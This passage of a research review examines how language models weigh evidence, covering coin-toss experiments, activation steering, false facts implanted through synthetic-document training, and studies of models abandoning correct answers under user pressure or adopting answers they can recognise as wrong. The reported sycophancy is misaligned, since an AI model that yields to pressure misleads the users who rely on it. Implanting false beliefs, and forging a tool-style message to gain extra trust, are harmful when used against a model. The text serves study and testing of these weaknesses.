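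In the smaller models, the continuation and the estimate responded to different evidence. When Llama 3.1 8B was given 64 tosses written out, its continuation followed the share of heads with a slope of 0.74, while the slope for its estimate was only 0.02. When it was given a reported rate, its estimate moved almost one for one with that rate and its continuation hardly changed. Qwen3-8B's estimate followed the record with a slope of 0.20 when it answered directly and 0.96 when it first counted the heads in writing. For Qwen3.8-27B, the slope was 0.97 without counting.

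A record of 64 tosses and a summary of the same 64 are identical evidence, so new tosses should move a model's estimate equally far after either one. The researchers found records and summaries that led a model to estimates within two percentage points of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six local models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. Only Qwen3-32B's estimate moved equally far in both cases.

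Different movement does not always mean different weight. Llama 3.1 8B's estimate moved 1.6 times as far after a summary, yet its weights for the record and the summary were 21 and 22. It expressed everything about the record on a compressed scale, old and new evidence alike. In the other models, the weights themselves often differed. Here are the results for the five larger Qwen models, where the correct answer is always 64:

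| Model | Record, expected heads in 100 | Summary, expected heads in 100 | Record, chance of heads next | Summary, chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, 64 tosses had the effect of 20 to 53 tosses when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When asked about the next toss, the largest models did treat records and summaries alike, but they gave both less than half the correct weight.

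The number of tosses stated in a summary sometimes had little effect on how much weight the model gave it. When the question was about the next hundred tosses, Llama 3.1 8B gave a summary of 8 tosses the weight of 71 tosses and a summary of 64 the weight of 52, with margins of error that overlap widely. Layout also affected how Llama responded to new tosses. Sixteen new tosses on a separate line moved its continuation with a slope of 0.36, against an ideal of 0.20, but the slope was zero when the same tosses continued the line of the old record.

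A weight can also be an average of several behaviours. When asked about the next hundred tosses, Qwen3-235B gave the summary an average weight of 100 tosses, but it didn't use that weight in any single answer. In 74% of the answers, it repeated the old proportion as if no new tosses had arrived. In the rest, it used other methods, such as adding the old and new counts. A tester should therefore look at the spread of answers before describing a weight as a model's disposition.

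For reported rates, the wording of the question mattered most. Qwen3-8B treated a reported rate as worth 288 tosses when asked about the next hundred tosses and 10 when asked about the next toss. A single number, w, also describes the response to a reported rate poorly. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time, and whose wrong reports carry no information, says the chance of heads is 25%. If 4 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the probability that the source is right rises to 99%. If 12 are heads, it falls to 1%. An ideal observer keeps relying on the report until the tosses contradict it strongly enough, then abandons it, whereas w describes a steady shift in weight from old evidence to new. Among the six local models, only Qwen3-32B both discounted an unreliable source at the start and gave up the source's claim after contrary tosses.

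These results are relevant to assistants that replace a long conversation with notes to save space. The notes may preserve every forecast and still change how the assistant responds to the next piece of evidence. No fixed correction would prevent this change, because a summary can count for more or less than the record it replaces.

### Counting in writing

Li and colleagues propose that the models store an answer but not the weight of evidence behind it, so they have to reread the text to recover that weight each time a question arrives. To test this in Llama 3.1 8B, they hid the first 48 of 64 old tosses from everything that came after the record. The model had still processed the later tosses with access to the earlier ones, so a stored total could have survived. The slope for content fell to 34% of its former value, and the weight fell to 29%. This fits the rereading account but does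 not rule out a stored total that the model also failed to retrieve.

Written reasoning provided a more direct test. When three Qwen models answered without reasoning first, they treated a record of 64 coin tosses as equivalent to 17 to 30 tosses, and a summary as equivalent to 16 to 107. When they wrote out their reasoning first, they treated both as equivalent to 58 to 67. In 94% to 99% of the reasoning texts, depending on the model, the model added the old and new counts and calculated one proportion from the total. The answer matched the written count even when that count was wrong. Qwen3-32B, for example, counted 26 heads where there were 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. For Qwen3.8-27B, 179 of the 183 answers that a miscount could have changed matched the mistaken count.

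A correct weight after reasoning therefore shows that the model can do the sum, but it doesn't show that the model's answers without reasoning rest on the right amount of evidence. Reasoning helped less with reported rates, which contain no count to add. In some reasoning texts the model ignored the source, in some it mixed the source's claim with the tosses, and in others it calculated the probability that the source was right.

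The study also tested three commercial models through their replies. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning switched off, treated 64 tosses as worth 67 to 72 when it saw them written out and 39 to 49 when it saw a summary. Gemini 4 Argon, also with reasoning off, treated them as worth 58 to 64 in both forms. Claude Opus 5.5 treated them as worth 66 in both forms, but its reasoning cannot be switched off and it reasoned before nearly every answer, so its result belongs with those of the reasoning Qwen models. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon may also have done calculations that don't appear in their replies. All three models treated a reported rate as worth about one or two tosses, and none revised an instruction.

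These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the question came at the end of the user's message for the commercial models but at the start of the model's own reply for the open models in the table. Moving the question to the end of the user's message was alone enough to change Qwen3-235B's next-toss weight from 28 to 16 for a record and from 32 to 44 for a summary. A tester who reports a weight also has to report the question and its position.

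Before running the three larger local models, the researchers wrote down seven predictions based on the smaller ones. Predictions about what affects weight (the question and the form of the evidence) held in five of six cases, but those about the exact pattern held in only three of the eight cases that could be judged. The general finding that form matters is therefore much better supported than any rule for predicting which form a new model will overweight. All of the evidence also concerns coins, where a count summarises everything relevant, which is not true of a doctor's notes or a set of news reports.

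### Beliefs installed by steering

Some methods give a model a belief without giving it evidence. One of them, activation steering, adds a pattern to a network's internal activity while it processes text. To make a pattern for "more heads", Li and colleagues subtracted the average activity after coin-toss records with 25% heads from the average after records with 75% heads. They added the pattern once, at the end of a record of 16 tosses, then supplied 16 new tosses and measured what share of the installed difference remained.

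| Model | Share surviving after steering | Share surviving from a real record |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | At most 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | At most 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.34 to 0.61 | 0.29 |

In the two smaller models, evidence from new tosses almost erased a steered belief that had looked the same as a real one. A neutral passage about a library, equal in length to the tosses, left the steered belief in place, so distance in the text did not cause the loss. Qwen3.8-27B kept the steered belief at least as well as a real one. It differs from the others in both design and generation, and the results don't show which difference matters.

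The researchers also tried to increase the weight of a short record directly, by adding the difference in the model's internal activity between records of 64 and 8 tosses. In Llama, the short record still had a weight of only 3 to 5 tosses, compared with 17 for the long one. Copying the activity at the end of a long record into a short one also failed to transfer its weight. These two failures do not rule out an internal representation of weight.

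Steering that stays on throughout the text behaves differently. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compared it with examples in the prompt. They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 answers that a character with a trait such as narcissism would give, then measured the probability that the model answered a new question in character. With the symbols renamed to avoid a clash with those above, their formula is

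log-odds of answering in character = b + g × s + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here b is the starting log-odds, s is the strength of the steering, and g is its effect per unit. N is the number of examples, γ scales their effect, and α sets how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks. If α were 0, every example would add the same amount. Steering adds a constant to the log-odds, as a change of prior would, while examples accumulate like evidence with diminishing returns.

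Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The model reaches even odds when √N = 6, or after 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds cuts this to 16 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64. A small change in steering can therefore greatly change the number of examples needed to change the model's behaviour.

The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five traits. The formula no longer held when steering became too strong, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The good fit cannot establish that steering changes a prior, because a constant push on the final answer would add the same term to the log-odds even if the model's starting assumptions had not changed.

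Li and colleagues found a constant offset of this kind when they kept their own steering pattern in place in Llama. In Qwen3.8-27B the offset grew as new tosses arrived, so the formula does not fit. It also does not fit their single addition at the end of a record, because new evidence could remove most of the effect. A report that steering changed a model's belief should therefore state whether the steering was still on when the new evidence arrived.

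### Facts implanted by prompting, editing or training

Firmness is harder to measure for ordinary facts, because there is no clear way to express a belief about baking as a number of observations. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, instead implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B and tested whether the facts affected its answers to related questions and survived challenges. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The researchers compared three methods of implanting the facts: a persuasive system prompt, direct edits to the network's parameters, and further training on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a false fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

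Direct edits performed poorly throughout. Prompting and training both led the model to use the false fact in tasks that did not mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. If those had been the only tests, prompting and training would have looked about equally successful.

To challenge the model's belief in a false fact, the researchers told it that some of its training had been false and that it should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a passage that assumed the fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns. Beliefs from the prompt often collapsed under these challenges, while beliefs from training mostly survived, except when the fact was plainly absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning also made little difference to beliefs from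 training.

The verdict could still depend on the question, as it did with coins. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so neither "deep" nor "shallow" fully describes that belief.

These tests can rank the methods, but they do not quantify how firmly the beliefs are held. An argument from another model has no known likelihood ratio, and instructing a model to doubt its training directs its answer as well as giving it a reason to revise its belief. Abandoning a false claim from a system prompt may be good updating, since one paragraph of assertion is weak evidence against what the model learned in training. By the same standard, a trained belief that survives a sound argument against it is held too firmly.

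Li and colleagues suggest an experiment that would combine the two kinds of measurement. Researchers would train two copies of a model to make the same prediction about a coin, one on examples that resemble tosses and the other directly on the target probability. They would then show both copies the same series of tosses that went against the prediction. If the copies revised their predictions at different rates, the training method would have affected how firmly the belief was held as well as its content.

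## Separating response to evidence from response to pressure and source

When Slocum and colleagues had Claude argue against an implanted fact, every message contained both an argument and a contradiction. A model that gave way may have found the argument convincing, or it may give way to anyone who disagrees. Ordinary conversations have the same ambiguity. When a user replies to an answer with "I don't think that's right" and the model changes its answer, it may be treating the reply as testimony from someone who might know better, which is reasonable. It may instead be trying to please the user, a tendency known as sycophancy. The model's first answer is also still in the prompt, which may make it more reluctant to change.

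A recent report on climate questions illustrates the difficulty. UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 models in 13 languages for *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which they presented at the COP31 conference in November 2026 (allAfrica, 2026). The models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly but often abandoned the science when users challenged them, according to Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) summarises the university's account, in which all 15 models in the challenge experiment eventually adopted a user's false claim under repeated pressure.

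The word "eventually" matters here. A model with only a 5% chance of giving way at each challenge has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 60 challenges. The result shows that a model can know the science and still fail to defend it, but it doesn't identify the disposition responsible. For that, the tester has to change one feature of the conversation at a time:

| What the tester changes | What the difference measures |
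|---|---|
| The stated accuracy of whoever disagrees | Response to the disagreement as evidence |
| Whether the message disagrees, agrees or takes no side | Response to contradiction, as distinct from being asked again |
| Whether the opinion is the user's or someone else's | Deference to the user |
| Whether the model can see its first answer | The pull of its own earlier words |

It is best to test every combination of these features, because the effect of one can mask the effect of another. For example, a model that sticks too closely to its visible answers and also overreacts to criticism may seem to respond about correctly.

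### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model has a credence of 0.8 in the one it chose. An adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. The likelihood ratio against the model's answer is 0.7/0.3, so the odds in favor of that answer fall from 4 to 1.71 and the model's credence in it falls to 0.63. The model should become less confident but keep its answer. The table extends the calculation to other advisers.

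| Adviser's accuracy | Credence in the first answer if the adviser disagrees | Credence if the adviser agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 70% | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.97 |

The model should switch to the adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy on such questions is higher than the model's credence in its own answer. This holds even if the two tend to make the same mistakes, because when they disagree about a question with two options, exactly one of them is right, and more often it is the more accurate one.

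The table also shows that disagreement should move a confident model further than agreement does. If an adviser is right 80% of the time, disagreement should lower the model's credence by 30 points and agreement should raise it by 14. A model can therefore lose more confidence from criticism than it gains from support without being biased, so the tester has to compare each change with the ideal one.

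### Hiding the model's first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. The figures here come from the July 2025 preprint. In the first turn, a model chose between two latitudes for a city. In the second, the researchers told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer, the opposite answer or an answer masked as "xx". It could then change its answer. The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could pair any advice with any accuracy.

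They also varied whether the second prompt displayed the model's own first answer or replaced it with "xx". Unlike a person, who would remember the first answer, a language model has access to it only if the prompt includes it. The two displays, three kinds of advice and six accuracy levels made 36 conditions, and the main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each. The researchers rescaled the model's token probabilities to match how often it was right, then used them as its credences.

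Gemma switched answers in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. When its first answer was visible and the advice was hidden, it never switched, and its average credence in that answer was 21 percentage points too high, even though seeing the answer gave it no new information about the city. Psychologists call this a choice-supportive bias.

When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice had the reverse effect. Gemma's credence in its original choice fell 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's, while supporting advice raised it by 1.10 times the ideal amount. Three other models could follow the advice:

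| Model | Changes after opposing advice, own answer hidden | Changes after opposing advice, own answer shown | Fall in credence relative to ideal, opposing advice | Rise in credence relative to ideal, supporting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – |

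The last two columns are for hidden answers, and o1-preview has no entries there because OpenAI did not expose its token probabilities. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, did not follow the advice at all.

In the condition that corresponds to an ordinary conversation, Gemma could see its first answer and received opposing advice. Its credence in that answer was on average 9 points too high, which looks like mild stubbornness. When the answer was hidden, the same advice left its credence 30 points too low. Seeing its earlier answer had raised Gemma's credence enough to mask a large overreaction to opposing advice.

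### Whether the models react specially to criticism

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models are hypersensitive specifically to contradiction. The contrast between 2.58 and 1.10 supports this less than it seems to, because a model that overreacts equally to all advice can produce a similar contrast. For example, a model might have a credence of 0.8, an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and an evidence coefficient of 2 for both opposing and supporting advice. Opposing advice lowers its credence to 0.20, twice the ideal fall. Supporting advice raises it to 0.985, only 1.3 times the ideal rise, because there is little room left below 1. If the model also has a prior coefficient of 0.5, the ratios become 2.3 and 1.2.

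An adviser who merely guesses can separate the two explanations. Its opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1, and doubling a log-odds change of zero still gives zero. A model that overreacts equally to all evidence should therefore ignore this adviser. Kumaran and colleagues estimated how confident Gemma had to be, with its first answer hidden, to keep its choice at least half the time:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Credence needed to keep the answer, ideal observer | Credence needed to keep the answer, Gemma 3 12B |
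|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The prompt stated that 50% was chance, yet Gemma treated the guesser's disagreement as if it came from an adviser who was right 77% of the time. No pair of positive coefficients would make a model with a credence of 0.7 switch on advice that is right only 50% of the time. Gemma was therefore responding partly to the contradiction itself. The other two rows are less clear-cut, because an adviser with 60% accuracy overall could do better on the questions that are easy for Gemma.

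The invitation to change the answer is an unlikely cause, because it also appeared when the advice was hidden, and Gemma's credence was almost exactly right on average when both answers were hidden. A tendency to agree with the user is not an obvious cause either, since the opinion came from a third party. But Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the effect may arise because models learn from human approval to give way to whoever objects.

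Three further experiments examined why Gemma stuck to its visible answers. In one, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes displayed the wrong number as its earlier choice. Gemma corrected the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials but changed its own answer in only 8.8%, so it was not just copying what was displayed. In another, the cities were fictitious and the prompt listed the latitudes of all 400. Gemma still changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2% of trials) than when it was not (33.2%). This makes it unlikely that Gemma favored its visible answers only because they were in the prompt and the relevant knowledge was not.

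The third experiment attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials, compared with 31.3% when it was hidden, so the bias had disappeared. This is the best evidence that authorship matters. If an earlier answer deserves some weight because two noisy attempts are better than one, another model's answer deserves weight too, and perhaps more, because it is less likely to contain the same errors.

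All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* reports experiments across 19 models showing that agents can also favour their initial choices when they recall or evaluate options. It is not yet known whether the leading models of late 2026 show both halves of Gemma's pattern. The test would be easy to repeat, since counting changed answers doesn't require access to token probabilities.

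### The same opinion from the user and from someone else

The fictitious adviser cannot show whether a model gives extra weight to the user's opinion. To test this, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of the same question. The first gave some evidence and no opinion. The second added that a person with a common first name believed a certain outcome would occur, and the third replaced the name with "I". The questions asked how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether people in a given country would accept some behaviour.

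The change in log-odds from no opinion to the named person's opinion measures how the model responds to someone's view. The further change when the opinion is the user's instead measures the effect of whose view it is. The last column converts this second change into percentage points for a credence of 50%.

| Model | Shift for a named person's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's | Further shift near 50% |
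|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 26 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 15 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 9 points |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 5 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 2 points |

The usual test for sycophancy compares only the first and third versions. By that measure, GPT-4o mini (total shift 0.40) is more sycophantic than Phi-4 (0.29). But GPT-4o mini shifted nearly as much for a stranger, so most of its shift was general deference, and the extra effect of the user was less than half as large as it was for Phi-4.

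The result also depended on how the models' answers were collected. These figures come from a single stated percentage with the randomness setting at zero. When Atwell and colleagues instead averaged five answers sampled with more randomness, the user's extra effect on Llama 3.2 1B fell from 1.16 to 0.35, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.07 to 0.12. The whole measurement also depends on a short introduction, and Jhang's comparison of "you learned" with "someone said" showed how much that wording can matter.

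The further shift may also not be due only to sycophancy. A user who asks how a negotiation will end may know more about it than a stranger does, and a model could reasonably give the user's view more weight. But mentioning only one stranger's opinion can suggest that the user shares it, as Atwell and colleagues acknowledge, so the first step may include some sycophancy. Telling the model that the user and the stranger are equally accurate, much as Kumaran and colleagues stated their adviser's accuracy, would remove the first problem.

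### When yielding brings the answer closer to Bayes' rule

Atwell and colleagues also measured whether the user's opinion made the models less coherent. They compared the posteriors each model stated, with and without the opinion, to those implied by its own prior and likelihoods. For Claude Haiku 4.5, adding the opinion hardly changed the typical error overall. The error grew by 3 points where the model had already moved too far and shrank by 9 points where it had not moved far enough.

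Sycophancy can reduce a model's error, as in the cough example from the section on self-consistency. The model's own likelihoods implied a 50% chance of pneumonia, but it answered 35%. If the user adds "I think it's pneumonia" and the model raises its answer to 48%, its error shrinks from 15 points to 2. Unless the user's opinion is informative, the model has no new medical information. A tester who looked only at the final error would credit the model with better reasoning.

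This measure gives the user's opinion no weight, because the posterior is calculated from the evidence alone. That is a strict standard for a method meant to allow for rational deference. It also means that part of the result follows from arithmetic, since a model's error must grow if its estimate is already too high and the opinion pushes it higher.

Atwell and colleagues tried to train out this error by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on its own most coherent answers, using the same target whether the prompt contained no opinion, a stranger's or the user's. The user's extra effect fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The model had largely switched from deferring to the user to deferring to anyone. Reporting only the difference between user and stranger would have made the training look almost completely successful.

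### How a proposed answer takes hold

An adviser can often choose from thousands of answers to propose, and some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how models respond to such advice, using twelve open models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. They ran more than ten million trials in eight areas, including arithmetic, logic, physics and genetics. For each problem, they separately measured whether the model could solve it alone, whether it could judge a proposed answer, and whether it adopted that answer when a user or a software tool supplied it.

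They describe the response with a law that closely resembles the log-odds regression:

log [p(v) / p(y)] = a × log [q(v) / q(y)] + t

Here v is the proposed answer and y is any other answer. The model's probabilities are q before the message and p after it. The prior coefficient a determines how much the model's original preference between the two answers still counts. The tilt t is the message's push toward the proposed answer, and it can depend on the source, the wording and any check the model makes.

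For an ideal observer, a is 1, and the tilt depends on how reliable the source is and how often it makes this particular mistake. For example, if the source is right half the time and spreads its errors evenly over 20 wrong answers, it is 20 times as likely to propose an answer when that answer is right as when a particular other answer is right. The tilt is then log 20, or 3.0.

In one of Kawada and Kellis's examples, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, which makes 127, and a calculator reports 137. Suppose that, before the report, the model gives 127 a probability of 0.8, 137 a probability of 0.1 and 138 a probability of 0.001. If the calculator has the reliability just described, the odds after its report are as follows:

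| Calculator's report | Odds of the report against 127 with a = 1 | Odds with a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 137 | 2.5 to 1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| 138 | 1 to 40 | 1.4 to 1 |

An ideal observer with these probabilities would accept 137, which it already considered plausible, and reject 138, whereas a model with a = 0.4 accepts both. On arithmetic, the measured prior coefficients ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 across the nine models in the main tests, so the models heavily discounted their own views once someone proposed an answer.

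The coefficient was higher when a user proposed the answer than when a tool reported the same number, so models kept more of their own view against a user. If models gave way mainly to please the user, one would expect the opposite. The difference also means that the source changes how much the model's earlier view counts, rather than only adding a fixed amount of persuasion.

Some of the shortfall from 1 could come from differences in wording. Prompts with and without a proposed answer are necessarily worded differently, and random differences in the model's probabilities between the two would pull the estimated coefficient towards zero. A tester can check for this by comparing two differently worded prompts that contain no proposal. If the coefficient between them is well below 1, wording is responsible for part of the apparent neglect.

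Even with a low prior coefficient, a model is more easily persuaded of answers it already finds plausible. A source that shares its typical mistakes is therefore more likely to mislead it than one that makes random mistakes equally often. Two language models trained on similar text may well share typical mistakes, and if they do, their agreement deserves less confidence than their separate accuracies suggest.

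The same source can also help one model and harm another. Kawada and Kellis calculate the accuracy above which consulting it pays:

minimum accuracy = (G − W) / (C − W)

G is the model's accuracy on its own, C its accuracy after a correct proposal and W its accuracy after a wrong one. Suppose a strong model has G = 0.80, C = 0.98 and W = 0.40, while a weak one has G = 0.30, C = 0.95 and W = 0.15. Proposals raise the strong model's accuracy only if their source is right at least 69% of the time, but for the weak model 19% is enough. A source that is right half the time would improve the weak model's answers and make the strong one's worse, so deference that is sensible in one model can be a fault in a more capable one.

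### Adopting answers that the model can reject

If a model gives an answer that it judges to be wrong, the message has changed its output without changing its judgment. Kawada and Kellis found that in logic problems, where a solution has to satisfy a list of conditions, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong solutions that they had correctly rejected in a separate check. In scientific problems, the rate reached 99.4%. One model adopted every invalid solution when asked to solve the problem, although it rejected all of them when asked to check them.

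A model that calls everything invalid would also reject every wrong answer, so the check is informative only if the model also accepts valid answers. The check and the problem were also in separate prompts, so a model that could spot the error in a bad solution may still have adopted it without examining it. Longer reasoning before the answer reduced adoption in one model, as one would expect if that model had not been checking the solutions.

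Experiments on the models' internal activity suggest that skipping the check does not fully explain the behavior. A Llama model's activity showed whether it represented a proposed answer as valid, but altering that representation barely changed its decision. In a Gemma model, the corresponding change did affect the answer. So a model can correctly represent whether an answer is valid without that representation having much effect on its decision, though this varies between models.

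To help distinguish a change in belief from compliance, a tester can branch the conversation after a user disagrees, asking the model for an answer in one copy and for the probability of each answer in the other. If the answer changes but the probabilities don't, that suggests compliance. If both change, the model may have updated its belief, although pressure from the user can also shift the probabilities it states.

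### Hearing the same claim again

The climate experiment relied on repeated pressure, and the value of a repetition depends on who would repeat the claim. Its likelihood ratio is

P(repeats the claim | the claim is true) / P(repeats the claim | the claim is false)

where both probabilities apply to someone who has already made the claim once. If 80% of people who are right would insist and 60% of people who are wrong would, the ratio is 1.33, so insistence is weak evidence. If a tester's script repeats every false claim regardless, the ratio is 1, and a model that knew this should not move at all. A model talking to an ordinary user doesn't know which case it is in, but people often insist on false claims, so the ratio is unlikely to be large.

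Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 in its answer and a user raises an objection with a likelihood ratio of 2 against it. The credence should fall to 0.90. If the user then repeats the objection four times without adding anything, the credence should stay at 0.90. If the model instead counts each repetition as a new objection, its credence falls to 0.37 after the fifth message. This is the same error as double counting copied reports, except that the copies arrive one after another.

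Several people making the same claim provide more evidence than one person repeating it, unless they all got it from one website. A tester can test for this difference by having the same claim come from one user five times, from five people who share a source, and from five people with independent sources.

The law of Kawada and Kellis suggests how repetition could overcome even a strong belief. Each message multiplies the earlier log-odds by the prior coefficient. Say a model favours the true answer over a false one by 1,000 to 1, with a prior coefficient of 0.6 and a tilt of 3 towards the false answer. The first message raises the false answer's probability to 0.24, and the second raises it to 0.91. An ideal observer that gave the first message the same tilt and ignored the repetition would stop at 0.02. One that mistook the two messages for independent evidence would reach 0.29.

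This calculation assumes that the second message works in the same way as the first. In tests with two messages, Kawada and Kellis found the order effects that the law predicts. They also found that two messages together moved the models by less than the sum of their separate effects. A model might also recognise an exact repetition and discount it. The calculation shows only that a model could give in to persistence without being disposed to please, because each message weakens its original view.

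In a running conversation, the model also sees its own replies. Each defence of its answer may make it more resistant, and a concession may make it less so. In the even-number experiment, Gemma failed to correct a wrong answer shown as its own in about a quarter of trials, although the question was trivial. One lapse could therefore last for the rest of a conversation, and a count of models that "eventually" gave in would not distinguish it from a slow change of mind.

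A better test of repetition uses matched conversations of equal length. In the first, the user repeats the false claim. In the second, the user only asks the model to answer again, which measures how often it changes its answer without any disagreement. In the third, the model starts with a wrong answer and the user repeats the correct one. Without this conversation, a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score. In the fourth, the user gives a new and relevant reason each time. The tester can also put all the repetitions into one fresh prompt, without the model's replies, to measure the effect of the claims alone. A model that changes its answer in the fourth conversation but hardly at all in the first is responding to reasons.

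### Trust learned in training

A model may respond differently to a tool's report and a user's remark because training taught it that one is more reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can learn this. They fine-tuned language models on invented definitions, each marked with a random string of characters. Definitions with one string agreed with the questions and answers in the same training data, while those with another string did not. They then trained the models on new definitions with the same strings but no accompanying questions. The models later made more use of the new definitions that carried the reliable string.

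The strings had no meaning of their own, so the models could only have learned from the strings' track record. This makes the experiment a useful precedent for testing source trust, because a real name, such as a newspaper's, brings associations that the tester cannot control. But the experiment concerned changes to the model's parameters during training, while most of the tests described so far present evidence in a prompt. A model that learned more from a trusted source in training need not give that source more weight when it appears in a prompt.

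Trust that depends on a label is also easy to exploit. Kawada and Kellis found that a user's message received extra weight when it was worded as a calculator's report, which any user can write. A model that reads only the text cannot reliably tell a real calculator's output from an imitation. Kawada and Kellis therefore recommend authenticating tool outputs outside the text, for example with a cryptographic code that a user cannot forge.

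To find out whether a model's trust in a source is a fixed habit or an estimate of reliability, a tester can give the source a new track record. The prompt might show twenty earlier reports from a calculator alongside the correct answers, with the calculator right 18 times in one version and 8 times in another. An ideal observer would trust the calculator much more in the first version. A model that gives its next report equal weight in both is responding to the label "calculator". If the model distinguishes between the two versions, the tester can swap the labels, giving the user the good record and the calculator the bad one, and measure how much of the original preference for the calculator remains.

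## Ruling out other dispositions that would produce the same responses

A model that gives too little weight to a calculator's report may treat calculators as unreliable, or it may give too little weight to all evidence. A disposition is identifiable if the available observations could single it out from the other candidates. Repeating a test doesn't help if two dispositions lead to the same answer in every trial.

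### Half-strength evidence or a distrusted source

Suppose the prior is 0.5 and a source that the prompt describes as 80% accurate supports the claim. The ideal observer answers 0.8, while two other agents answer 2/3. The half-strength agent believes the description, but its evidence coefficient is 0.5, so it treats a likelihood ratio of 4 as 2. The distrustful agent follows Bayes' rule exactly but believes that a source described this way is right only two-thirds of the time, which also makes the likelihood ratio 2.

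Varying the prior doesn't separate these agents, because both give it full weight. Adding independent reports doesn't either, because each supporting report doubles the odds for both. A source with a different stated accuracy may separate them, depending on the form the distrust takes. The last three columns of the table show agents that distrust sources in different ways. "All alike" thinks every source is right two times in three. "Perhaps guessing" gives each report a 5/9 chance of being as accurate as described and otherwise treats it as a coin toss. "In step" takes the square root of the stated odds of being right, so it turns 9 to 1 into 3 to 1.

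| Stated accuracy | Half-strength agent | All alike | Perhaps guessing | In step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

A tester can easily detect the agent that treats all sources alike by using a 90% source. The agent that suspects guessing is harder to detect. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the tester needs about 100 answers with the 90% source for an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.72 from 0.75, but only about five with the 99% source. The agent that discounts in step gives the same answers as the half-strength agent at every accuracy, so no experiment of this kind could distinguish them.

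The tester can then ask a fresh copy of the model how often the source is right. The half-strength agent should answer 80%, and the distrustful one 67%. But the prompt already gives the 80% figure, so a distrustful model may repeat it.

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, avoided this problem by not telling the models how accurate a simulated participant was. Ten set-ups of OpenAI and Anthropic models judged which of two urns a chip came from. The participant, who was truthful 80% of the time, reported the colour of another chip, and each model estimated the participant's reliability before giving its final credence.

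The models also explained their figures, but the explanations were a poor guide to them. GPT-5.6 Luna noted that it had no independent information about one participant's honesty and gave a reliability of 0.5, which makes the report worthless as evidence. Claude Opus 5 similarly noted that it had no track record for another participant, but gave 0.9. A tester should therefore rely on the number rather than the explanation, and check that the number predicts the final credence the model gives in a separate conversation.

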